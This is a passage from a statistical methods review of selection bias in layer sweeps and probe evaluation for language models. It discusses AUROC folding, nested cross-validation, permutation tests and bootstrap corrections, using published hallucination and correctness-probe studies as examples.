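| GSM8K | 1.6 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH-500 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 15.1 | 1.4 |

The paper's headline figures for MMLU-Pro are slightly lower, at 3.09 and 18.87 points. They measure what the paper calls optimism, which is the winner's score minus the true accuracy of the best configuration. Selection bias is the winner's score minus the winner's own true accuracy, so it equals optimism plus regret.

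Testing every configuration on the same questions reduces the bias by a factor of four to seven, because each configuration is then tested on eight times as many questions and much of the remaining noise is common to all configurations. Layer sweeps normally use this design, since every probe scores the same answers.

These results can also be used to check the formula. In the separate design on MMLU-Pro, the scores had a standard error of about 17 points, so the largest of the eight noise terms should average 17 × 1.42 = 24.2 points, and the measured value was 24.1. In the shared design, the standard error was about 6 points, which would give 8.5 points if the noise were independent. The measured value of 5.2 points corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.64. The selection bias was smaller than the largest noise term in both designs because the configurations weren't equally good,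 and a weaker one needs a larger noise term to score highest.

The normal approximation is less reliable for very small tests. Viakhirev and colleagues replaced the real noise with normal noise of the same variances and correlations, and compared the optimism across hundreds of cases. The real optimism was typically 60% of what the normal model predicted with 16 questions in total, and 96% with 1,024.

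### The worst case

The paper's main results are upper bounds that hold for any noise distribution, as long as each score is right on average. They therefore apply to AUROC as well. Let V be the sum of the K scores' variances. The largest noise term then averages at most

- √((K − 1)/(2K)) × √V if the noise is independent
- ((K − 1)/K) × √V if no two scores have negatively correlated noise

Both bounds are sharp, meaning that some noise distribution reaches them. If all configurations have the same standard error s, then √V is s√K, and the bounds become s√((K − 1)/2) and s(K − 1)/√K. In multiples of s:

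| Configurations | Normal, independent | Upper bound, independent | Upper bound, no negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.87 | 2.47 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 3.94 | 5.48 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 7.97 | 11.2 |

The bound is higher for correlated noise, even though correlation reduces the bias in the normal formula. This is because the condition rules out negative correlations but still allows very unusual noise, such as a large boost to one randomly chosen configuration in each test. Noise in neighbouring layers is unlikely to behave that way. For a sweep over 32 or more layers, the bounds are too loose to estimate the bias, and the normal formula is the better guide. For two or three configurations, the bound for independent noise is only about a fifth to a quarter above the normal value.

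### A pilot study that picked the wrong layer

A layer sweep by Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, shows how little a small pilot can establish. They studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and a prompt that tells it to verify what it sees before answering. They wanted to predict when this prompt would change the model's answer. Their signal was attention entropy, which measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over the input. They computed its AUROC at all 32 layers on 100 questions, and report results on 489 questions for four of the layers:

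| Layer | Pilot, 100 questions | Validation, 489 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| 23 | 0.643 | 0.796 |
| 30 | 0.675 | 0.298 |
| 31 | 0.516 | 0.317 |

Layer 30 scored highest in the pilot, but on the larger set it ranked the questions in the wrong direction. Layer 23 did best of the four on that set, and the researchers used it in their method.

The pilot had far too few positives to choose between 32 layers. On 2,910 questions of the same kind, the prompt changed 177 answers, or 6%. At that rate the pilot contained about six changed answers, so the standard error of a layer's AUROC was about 0.12. About 15% of the time, a single useless layer would have an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as layer 30's.

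Selection bias alone doesn't explain a fall to 0.298, though. If layer 30 had ranked first by luck, its AUROC should have dropped back towards that of a typical layer, not far below 0.5. A reversed score is a likelier explanation. All 32 pilot AUROCs lie between 0.501 and 0.675, whereas noise this large should have pushed several weak layers below 0.5. This suggests that each pilot figure is the higher of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, although Huang and colleagues don't mention this. Layer 30's original pilot AUROC would then have been 0.325, close to its later 0.298. If so, the signal was fairly stable but had the wrong sign, and Huang and colleagues were right to reject it as it stood but wrong to call it unstable.

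Layer 23's AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.60 on the easiest of the full question sets and 0.67 on the other two. Some decline is expected, because the layer was chosen partly for its high score, but a drop of 0.13 to 0.20 is larger than selection among a few layers would usually produce. The sets may have differed in other ways.

### Folding AUROC around 0.5

Reporting the higher of AUROC and 1 − AUROC is called folding. It adds a second selection on top of the choice of layer, because the evaluator also picks the better of two directions after seeing the labels.

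After folding, an AUROC of 0.5 no longer represents chance. For a useless detector tested on 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, the AUROC has a standard error of 0.047 and averages about 0.54 once folded. Folding the AUROC from each cross-validation fold before averaging inflates the result more, since each fold is smaller and noisier. In a layer sweep, folding nearly doubles the number of draws, but this raises the average best score of 32 independent useless probes only from 0.60 to 0.61. Folding does more harm by hiding AUROCs below 0.5, from which readers could have seen that the signal was noise or pointed the wrong way.

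*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) folds the AUROCs of probes that predict whether a reasoning model will ever finish its reasoning on a competition problem. The model finished on about 124 of the 200 problems. The best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608. The first and last layers had AUROCs of 0.536 and 0.541, which the paper describes as near chance.

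With this many problems, a useless probe would have a folded AUROC of about 0.53, so those two layers are at chance. But the best of 28 independent useless probes would average about 0.60. Correlation between the layers would lower that figure, but 0.608 is still weak evidence of a signal. The paper justifies folding by a "label-flip ambiguity" in linear probes. But these probes were logistic regressions trained on labels, which fix the direction of the score, so an AUROC below 0.5 on held-out data is a bad result.

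Another experiment in the paper is more convincing because Oladri and colleagues chose layer 16 beforehand. They tested it at nine points in the reasoning, and its AUROC ranged from 0.561 to 0.615. It was higher than that of a baseline using only the visible output at eight of the nine points. They folded both sets of scores, so folding gave neither an obvious advantage. The layer's AUROC averaged 0.035 higher than the baseline's, with a p-value of 0.063.

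Folding does no harm when it helps the method the researchers are arguing against. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) disclose that they chose the direction of a rival score on the full dataset to maximise its AUROC. The rival still reached only 0.51 to 0.58 on nine models, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for their own method.

### Comparing the best layer with the average layer

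*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) combines folding with a choice of layer. It tests whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. For each of 15 models, it trains one probe per layer and plots the largest distance of any probe's AUROC from 0.5 against the model's size. Larger models tend to have more layers, so their maximum is taken over more probes. On the study's 400 test prompts, the best folded AUROC of independent useless probes would rise from about 0.56 with 18 layers, as in the smallest Gemma model, to 0.58 with 80, as in Llama-3.1-70B. Sampling noise can therefore explain only a little of an upward trend, but the comparison still favors larger models. The study also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, and their results didn't follow the trend.

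Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used a similar method and published both the highest and the mean AUROC over layers. Averaged across the 36 model variants in their table, the highest AUROC is 0.729 and the mean is 0.526. The mean is below 0.5 for 12 of the variants.

Publishing both the best layer's score and the average over all layers is useful because the gap between them is a rough upper bound on the selection bias. If all layers were equally good, the gap would equal the bias on average, since averaging over all layers involves no selection. If some layers really are better, the gap also includes those true differences. The selection bias therefore can't be large when the measured scores are nearly the same across layers.

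Nayan and colleagues interpret the large gap as a sign that the signal sits in particular layers. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, since the best of 32 independent useless probes would have an average AUROC of 0.56 on 400 prompts, or 0.62 on 100. But chance could also enter in another way, because they trained the probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another. At many layers, the learned direction may have little to do with the new labels and still happen to correlate with them, positively or negatively. Adding test prompts from the same dataset wouldn't remove this effect, but testing on a different dataset would reveal it.

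The paper makes such a comparison for ten Gemma models, using a second dataset that controls for prompt format. The best layer stayed the same or moved by one in only three models. In others it jumped from layer 32 to 2, from 13 to 33 and from 46 to 2. By contrast, it hardly moved when the researchers reworded the prompts of the first dataset. In most of these models, the best layer therefore seems to be stable within a dataset but not across datasets. Someone who chose the layer on the first dataset could not expect 0.73 on the next one.

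### Studies that found almost no bias

Two studies of correctness probes report that selection bias is negligible. Both are probably right about its size, but it isn't clear that either tested the best score from a sweep of configurations.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested probes on three models and three datasets of prepared right and wrong answers. They repeated their evaluation with nested cross-validation, which chooses the configuration without using the data it is scored on. The estimates differed from those of ordinary cross-validation by at most 0.010.

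The formula predicts a small difference for this much data. The smallest dataset has 4,135 answers. If about half of them are wrong and the AUROC is 0.95, the standard error is about 0.0035. The AUROC of the best of 32 equally good layers would then be inflated by 0.007 if the noise were independent across layers, or by 0.002 if it had a correlation of 0.9. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because several answers belong to the same question and so aren't independent.

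It is less clear what Lee and colleagues compared. Their method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data and averages the probes from the top five. Its ordinary score involved no selection on test data, so there was little bias for nested cross-validation to correct. The score of the "oracle", the single layer with the highest AUROC, could be inflated, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether they included it in the comparison. Their table of results for different numbers of layers doesn't provide a check, because its entry for one layer is the oracle rather than a layer chosen on training data.

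Cho and colleagues describe their check as covering the choice of layer and of dimension, meaning the number of directions in the activations that the classifier uses. The detailed description lists only a search over dimensions. The results were:

| Model | Nested search over dimensions | Dimension fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 |

The first column gives scores from a fair, nested search and the second gives scores from a fixed setting of 8 dimensions, so the difference shows whether searching improves the score. For GPT-2-Large it did, by 0.026 or 0.027 depending on rounding. The paper takes this as evidence that its ordinary estimates are conservative, but a better setting would raise the nested score whether or not selection bias existed. Measuring the bias would require comparing the nested score with the highest score from the full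 sweep, which neither column contains.

Results from image recognition also suggest that the bias can be small on large test sets. Researchers had reused the same public benchmarks for years, which amounts to a very large search. According to Viakhirev and colleagues, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of these benchmarks and found that accuracy fell, but that overfitting to the old test sets didn't explain the fall.

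The formula gives a small bias when the rarer class has thousands of answers, when the configurations make nearly the same mistakes, or when one configuration is so much better than the rest that luck can't change which one scores highest. None of these conditions applies to someone choosing among 128 loosely related configurations on a dataset with 50 wrong answers.

### Choosing the wrong layer

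Scoring the winner on fresh data removes the inflation from its score, but it doesn't correct a bad choice. If the evaluator picked a mediocre layer because of noise, fresh data will give an accurate estimate of that layer's mediocre performance.

How much AUROC an evaluator loses by choosing a bad layer depends on how much the layers differ. In the results of Lee and colleagues, averaged over models and datasets, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.952, the middle layer 0.941, and a random layer and the last layer both 0.918. An evaluator who always took the middle layer would lose only 0.011 and wouldn't need a search. Choosing the last layer lost more on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.895 and the best layer 0.940.

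The data used to choose a configuration can also change a study's conclusion. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise unanswerable questions and then tested them on other datasets. They decided in advance to classify a model as failing to transfer if the average AUROC on other datasets was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average on the training datasets. For each model, they first used the layer with the best average AUROC within all four datasets, which meant the choice drew on labels from the datasets later used as tests. Four of the six models failed. When they chose the layer using the training dataset alone, all six failed.

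The chosen layer also depended on which datasets were averaged. Adding two more datasets changed it in three of the six models, in one case from layer 20 to layer 29. The lowest AUROC for transfer between mathematics and reading-comprehension questions then fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

### Tuning one method more than its rivals

A comparison is unfair if one method is tried in many configurations and the others in only one. Suppose two methods have a true AUROC of 0.70 in every configuration. If each AUROC estimate has a standard error of 0.045 and the estimates for different configurations have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 128 configurations of the first method will beat a single configuration of the second by about 0.037 on average.

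Fresh test data would remove a lead that is due entirely to luck. If the settings really matter, though, the tuned method would keep an advantage, because it would run at a good setting and its rival at an arbitrary one. The scores would be accurate, but they would partly measure how much effort the researchers put into tuning each method.

Lee and colleagues provide the figures to see how this works. They first compared LayerMix with a rival probe, SEP, that used much weaker regularisation. Regularisation keeps a probe's weights small so that it doesn't fit noise. They then gave the methods the same regularisation and reported these average AUROCs for three instruction-tuned models:

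| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SEP, last layer, weak regularisation | 0.889 |
| SEP, last layer, strong regularisation | 0.921 |
| Logistic regression, best layer, strong regularisation | 0.957 |
| LayerMix | 0.960 |

LayerMix led SEP by 0.071 in the original comparison, and equal regularisation removed 0.032 of that lead. Most of the rest appears to come from the choice of layer, because SEP was still limited to the last one while LayerMix could search all of them. LayerMix is only 0.003 ahead of a single well-regularised probe at the best layer. That probe's score may be slightly inflated, so the true gain from averaging several layers could be a little larger. Using one better layer would probably have captured nearly all of the gain over SEP, which the paper attributes to using several layers.

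A probe can also be compared with the model's own behaviour. Nayan and colleagues conclude that nearly every model encodes more about whether it is being tested than its answers reveal. They compare the highest AUROC from probes on 15 to 47 layers with a single AUROC for the model's answers. The two AUROCs also come from different datasets. The average layer's AUROC is 0.526, so the conclusion depends heavily on picking the best layer.

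### What a best-layer score can show

A best-layer score is legitimate evidence if the paper labels it as such and uses it for the right kind of claim. Kamiński and colleagues call theirs "an explicitly optimistic, descriptive upper bound". Picking the best layer can only raise the score, so a low score is strong evidence that the method doesn't work at any layer.

The same reasoning applies to conversations in which a user reveals the necessary information bit by bit. Probes trained on single questions had to detect whether the model had enough information to answer yet. Even at the best layer, they reached only 0.77 to 0.85 across four models, while probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93. Choosing the best layer for the single-question probes would have narrowed this gap, so selection bias can't explain it.

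A best-layer score can also show that some layer carries a signal, if the score is still significant after correcting for the number of layers tried. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by that number. With 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.60 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.017. After a sweep over 32 layers, the corrected value is 0.56, which is not evidence of a signal. An AUROC of 0.65 has a p-value of about 0.0008 and a corrected value of 0.024. The correction is stricter than necessary when the layers are highly correlated.

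The highest-scoring layer is not enough evidence to show where in the model the signal is strongest. In the sweep by Oladri and colleagues, layer 20 scored 0.608 and layer 21 scored 0.606, with standard deviations of 0.080 and 0.070 across the folds. The difference of 0.002 is too small relative to that variation to single out layer 20. Even the broader claim that the signal peaks in the upper-middle layers would need to be confirmed on a second set of problems.

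## Choosing a configuration and reporting it fairly

An evaluator choosing among 32 layers and several token aggregations has to settle on one combination, and the choice must not depend on the answers used to compute the reported score. The ways of ensuring this differ in how many labelled answers they use up and in how well the chosen configuration works on new data.

### A layer fixed in advance

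The rule that needs the least labelled data is to choose the layer and the aggregation before seeing any results. The measured AUROC then has no selection bias, and the evaluator can use every labelled answer for training or testing.

The middle layer is a reasonable default. It scored only 0.011 below the best layer in the data of Lee and colleagues. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, also found that their probes performed best at roughly half the model's depth on all three models they tried.

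In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer was always among the intermediate layers, but its exact position varied a lot between datasets and between models, so a default layer can still miss it. A fixed layer is therefore a good choice when labels are scarce, but if there are thousands of labels, it is better to use them to select the layer.

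### Selection on a validation set

With more labels, the evaluator can choose the layer by its validation AUROC and score only the winner on the test set. Bhandari and colleagues did this with questions from TriviaQA. Their probes read the activations at an added word, "True" or "False", and predict whether that word is the right verdict on the model's answer. They chose one layer per model on TriviaQA and kept it for two other datasets as well:

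| Model | Layer | Validation, TriviaQA | Test, TriviaQA | Test, HaluEval | Test, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 0.814 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 0.763 | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 0.792 | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

The test scores on TriviaQA are 0.05 to 0.08 below the validation scores, and most of this drop must have a cause other than selection bias. The validation set covers 2,000 questions. Even if each question counted as only one independent answer, picking the best of about 20 layers by chance would inflate the validation score by at most 0.02. The validation set also kept up to 32 different answers per question, while the test set kept at most one correct and one wrong answer. A drop from validation to test measures selection bias only if both sets were built in the same way.

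This rule works badly when the validation set is small, as in the pilot study with about six positives, and when the detector will be used on different data. The Qwen row shows the second problem. On TriviaQA validation data, the neural-network probe scored 0.792, while a much simpler probe, which uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its weights, scored 0.541. On PopQA, the simpler probe did better, scoring 0.672 against the neural network's 0.573. Labelling may have contributed, because models often asked for clarification on PopQA's obscure questions, and the grader marked those responses as wrong.

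### Selection on other datasets

Sometimes an evaluator has few labels for the task of interest but plenty for related tasks. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with as few as 25 labelled questions from the target dataset, far too few to compare 32 layers. They chose the layer using five other question sets instead. For each set, they fitted a simple probe at every layer on 70% of the questions and measured its AUROC on the other 30%. They then used the layer with the highest average AUROC across the five sets for the target dataset. Because this choice used no labels from the target dataset, they could train the detector on all the labelled target questions.

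The rule assumes that the same layer works well everywhere. The results of Nayan and colleagues and of Kamiński and colleagues in the previous section cast doubt on that. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), a study of claims that contradict their source, gives a more extreme case. Yen trained probes on one dataset and applied them to another kind of text. On held-out data from the training dataset, layer 20 had a mean accuracy of 0.88, against 0.82 for layer 28. But on one comparison in the new text, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.98 for layer 28.

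### A criterion that needs no labels

Wang and colleagues propose a rule called FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension), which uses only the shape of the activations. The intrinsic dimension of a layer is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. They estimate it from the distances between each answer's activations and those of the nearest and second-nearest other answers. If the points fill a space of d dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/d. For example, if the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first, the intrinsic dimension is about 20.

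This dimension tends to peak in the intermediate layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects wording, as the model prepares to write the next token. FEPoID checks the peaks in order, starting from the first layer. It skips a peak if the dimension drops for one layer, then rises at every layer to the end of a seven-layer window and finishes above the peak. It selects the layer of the first peak it doesn't skip.

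They trained the same kind of probe at the layer that each rule selected. These are average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Mistral-7B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Mistral-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
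| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratio of gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

The last two rows show that a plausible criterion can pick poor layers. FEPoID did at least as well as validation loss in every column, though the difference on the questions is small. On a smaller Llama model, validation loss scored slightly higher, at 0.711 against 0.706.

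Wang and colleagues compared the layer FEPoID chose for Llama-3.1-8B with the three layers on either side. That layer had the highest AUROC on three of five datasets and was about 0.002 or less behind on the other two. But neighbouring layers are an easy comparison. On TriviaQA, with the instruction-tuned version of the model, FEPoID's layer scored 0.752 and the layer with the lowest validation loss scored 0.786, so FEPoID's choice was at least 0.034 below the best layer.

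The comparison with validation loss also favors FEPoID because it omits the obvious alternative, choosing by validation AUROC. Loss depends on how well the probe's outputs match probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. Wang and colleagues also designed the rule after looking at how the dimension changed across layers, so choosing the rule and window was itself a search, although the rule worked on several models.

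FEPoID took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers and validation loss took about 30, so speed is little reason to prefer FEPoID. Labels weren't scarce either, since the probes needed around 9,000 labelled answers. The case for FEPoID is stronger when there are enough labels to train one probe but not enough left over to compare many.

### Nested cross-validation

A single split into training, validation and test data wastes labels, and with a few hundred answers the result depends heavily on which ones land in the test set. Nested cross-validation repeats the training, selection and testing on many splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to test whether a probe can predict, before a model starts writing a program, that the program will fail. The model, Qwen3-4B, attempted 444 programming tasks and failed 266. The probe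 reads the activations at the last token of the prompt.

There were 40 configurations, made up of eight layers and five strengths of regularisation. One round goes as follows:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks, about 89, as the outer test set. The other 355 form the outer training set.
2. Divide the outer training set into five parts. Train each of the 40 configurations on four parts and score it on the fifth, rotating until every part has served once.
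3. Pick the configuration with the highest average AUROC over the five parts.
4. Train that configuration again on all 355 tasks and score it once on the 89 tasks from step 1.

Di Cicco ran 50 such rounds and averaged the 50 scores from step 4, which gave an AUROC of 0.881. Each round needs 201 training runs, so the full evaluation needs 10,050. That many runs are quick for logistic regression on one list of numbers per task, but impractical for a detector that takes an hour to train.

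The winning layer changed from round to round:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won, out of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figure of 0.881 therefore estimates the AUROC of a probe chosen and trained by running steps 2 and 3 on about 355 tasks like these, whichever layer is selected. It is not an estimate for layer 30 or any other particular layer. To get a detector to use, the evaluator runs the same selection once on all 444 tasks. That detector's expected AUROC is about 0.881, perhaps slightly higher because it has more training data. Reporting the highest of the 50 scores, or the average over only the rounds in which layer 30 was selected, would reintroduce selection bias.

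Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, a 95% interval based on the variation between the 50 rounds. All 50 rounds draw on the same 444 tasks, so the interval measures only how precisely the average over rounds is estimated. Running four times as many rounds would halve it without adding any tasks. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.016 for an AUROC of 0.881 from 266 wrong and 178 correct answers, so 0.85 to 0.91 is a more realistic range for new tasks.

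Nested cross-validation only searches the configurations it is given. Di Cicco recorded the last eight of 36 layers, reasoning that deeper layers usually separate such properties better, but the two shallowest of the eight won 29 of the 50 rounds. A layer below 29 might have done better still. The method also can't protect against a change of data, since every split comes from the same pool. It doesn't help either if the evaluator keeps changing the pipeline and rerunning it until the score looks good, because the evaluator is then using the outer test sets to choose a configuration.

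### Keeping related answers together

All of these procedures give misleading scores if related examples end up on both sides of a split, as could have happened with the 12 questions about each endoscopy image. With ten answers per question and a random 80/20 split of the answers, the chance that none of the other nine answers to a test answer's question is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. If the model usually gets a question wrong, the probe can learn to recognise the question and flag every answer to it. The probe will then score well on the test set, but what it learned won't help it detect errors on new questions.

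Leakage usually raises the score, but Yen describes a case where it lowered it. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a passage that contradicts the model's memory and once with a passage that agrees with it. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, so the test example was nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label. The probe at layer 8 was right only 24% of the time. When Yen kept pairs together, accuracy rose to 56%. Comparing layers on the leaky split would have measured how strongly each one memorised the pairs.

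The remedy is to split the data by question instead of by answer. Each answer gets the identifier of its question, and all answers with the same identifier go to the same side of the split. If several questions share a passage or an image, their answers should get the identifier of that passage or image instead. In the study by Li, Wu and colleagues, each question had three wordings and five answers to each wording. All 15 answers stayed together, and "25 labelled questions" meant 25 questions, not 25 answers. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using one attempt per task.

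The inner folds of nested cross-validation should be split by question too. If only the outer folds are, the final score is still fair, but step 3 favours configurations that memorise questions and may pick one that does poorly on new questions. Any other step that learns from the data should also use only the training portion. Di Cicco, for example, used only the training tasks to work out how to rescale the activations and reduce their number of dimensions before fitting the regression.

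### Testing the best result against shuffled labels

Sometimes only a sweep is available, with the highest score picked from the test set itself. A permutation test can still show whether that maximum is more than luck. A version that accounts for the search, the max-statistic test, works like this:

1. Compute the AUROC of every configuration and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the right and wrong labels among the answers, so that no detector can have any skill. Recompute the AUROC of every configuration with the shuffled labels and record the highest.
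3. Repeat step 2 a few thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest AUROC is at least as high as the real one. Adding one to both counts, for the real labelling, keeps it from being zero.

If the probes were trained on the same answers through cross-validation, they have to be retrained after each shuffle of the labels. If a question has several answers, their labels should be moved together as a block.

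The max-statistic test evaluates every configuration on the same shuffled labels, so it accounts for the correlation between layers, which the Bonferroni correction doesn't. For example, with 32 layers, 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, and a noise correlation of 0.9, the best layer needs an AUROC of about 0.64 to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but only about 0.61 in the max-statistic test.

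Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the test to a much larger search. Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups matches how their opinions differ in Pew surveys, and scored 1,089 locations in the model, of which 1,024 were attention heads (small components within the layers). Each score was a rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the order matches perfectly. When the groups were shuffled, the best of the 1,024 heads often had a high correlation by chance. The 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on which attributes defined the groups.

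The real maxima were higher for all six pairs of attributes. Robbani also measured how much of each maximum survived when the data that chose the location didn't score it. One check chose on three prompt wordings and scored on a fourth, and the other chose on half of the groups and scored on the other half. Four of the six pairs show the range:

| Groups defined by | Highest correlation | Correlation on held-out data | p-value of the maximum |
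|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.0155 |

The last row shows the limits of the permutation test. The signal for race and religion is probably real, but on held-out data it is only about half to two thirds of the headline figure. The top-ranked head in that case varied almost at random from one half of the groups to the next.

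### What arbitrary directions score

A maximum AUROC can pass the permutation test and still be weak evidence of what the probe has learned, and Yen's study is the clearest example. Yen altered one year in biographies of well-known people and told Qwen2.5-7B to split each text into single claims and check them against what it knew. In some claims the model restored the true year, contradicting the text. Yen then applied a probe trained on a different dataset to recognise conflicts between a text and the model's memory. If the probe could find the contradicting claims, the two situations might share a mechanism.

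The best of 21 layers separated these claims from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94. In a stricter comparison of 108 claims that restored the true year with 62 that copied the altered one, the best layer reached 0.98. Both results passed the max-statistic test with p = 0.0005, the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can give.

Yen next replaced the probe's weights with random numbers. At the last layer, the middle 95% of these random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91 in the stricter comparison, although one might expect an untrained direction to score close to 0.5. The ranges were wide at every other layer too.

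That can happen, for example, if the activations vary almost entirely along one axis, and that axis separates the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.9. Any direction that isn't exactly at right angles to the axis then gives the same ranking or its reverse, so half of all random probes score 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Yen thinks something like this is plausible but didn't test it. The claims were easy to tell apart, since probes trained directly on them reached 0.96 or more at every layer.

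Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe's scores are related to the labels at all. They were, as nearly any direction's scores would be. Comparing the trained probe with random directions tests whether it does better than an arbitrary direction. After correction for 21 layers, only the last layer's probe did, and that result depended on how Yen drew the random directions. It held for directions spread evenly (corrected p-values of 0.03 and 0.02 in the two comparisons) and for directions that followed the variation in the probe's training data, but not for directions that followed the variation in the claims themselves (0.19 and 0.15).

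Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter. When Yen had the model regenerate all the claims five times, the AUROC at any given layer had a standard deviation of at most about 0.025. But a fixed random direction would have been just as stable.

An operator who only wants to catch the contradicting claims can reasonably rely on the AUROC of 0.94, however random directions score, if the new claims come from the same source and labelled examples confirm the score. The random-direction test matters for the further claim that a probe has found a general signal of conflict or error. A probe applied to new data may get a high AUROC because its direction happened to point the right way, and it may point the wrong way on the next dataset. The test needs no training, and it is most informative when the probe was trained on one dataset and scored on another.

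### Correcting the winner's score without fresh data

If the sweep used all the labelled answers, there are two ways to get a fairer AUROC for the winning configuration. One is to split the answers, choosing the layer on one half and scoring it on the other. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. With 50 wrong and 150 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.064 on half the answers, compared with 0.045 on all of them. The bias avoided is about 0.029 if there are 32 equally good layers with a noise correlation of 0.9, so the split estimate is then farther from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected maximum.

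Cross-fitting reverses most of the increase in standard error caused by splitting the data. The evaluator swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the two scores, which brings the standard error back to roughly 0.045. The evaluator may choose a different layer on each half, so the average, like the result of nested cross-validation, describes the selection procedure rather than any one layer.

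The other approach keeps all the data together, estimates the bias and subtracts it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for leaderboards of language models, where the configurations are the models and the score is the share of tasks solved. They draw a random sample of the tasks with replacement, find the model that scores highest on it and measure how much its score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess over thousands of samples estimates the bias.

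They draw samples smaller than the full set, for example 268 of 500 tasks. In an ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks from the 500, the observed winner starts each round with the lead it gained by luck, so other models win too rarely and the estimate is too low. Smaller samples are noisier, and the noise outweighs that lead. It also makes the average excess too large for the full set, so they multiply the excess by the square root of 268/500, or 0.73.

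They checked the correction on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, where they knew each model's true score. The first and last columns are their figures for the winner, in percentage points, and the standard deviation follows from them:

| Winner's score | Average error (bias) | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.97 |
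| Corrected | 0.21 | 1.54 | 1.55 |

The correction removed 85% of the bias but made the scores slightly more variable. Total error fell by about a fifth. On real data, the winner was chosen using half of the tasks, and its score on that half was compared with its score on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the gap was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The correction worked less well on small benchmarks. With 25 tasks in each half, it was 1.6 points too large on one benchmark and 3.2 too small on another.

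The same method works for a layer sweep if the evaluator resamples questions and recomputes every layer's AUROC each time. The proofs by Xu and colleagues cover average scores, not AUROC, so the result is approximate.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such corrections for experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and found that no method was always best. Cross-fitting predicted the winner's true performance with the least bias when the treatments were equal or moderately different. When one was much better, the uncorrected score did best, because luck rarely decided the winner. The size of the bootstrap samples changed the results a lot, whereas Xu and colleagues found their adjustments stable over a wide range of sizes. The difference may come from the amount of data, since most of the leaderboards had hundreds of tasks.

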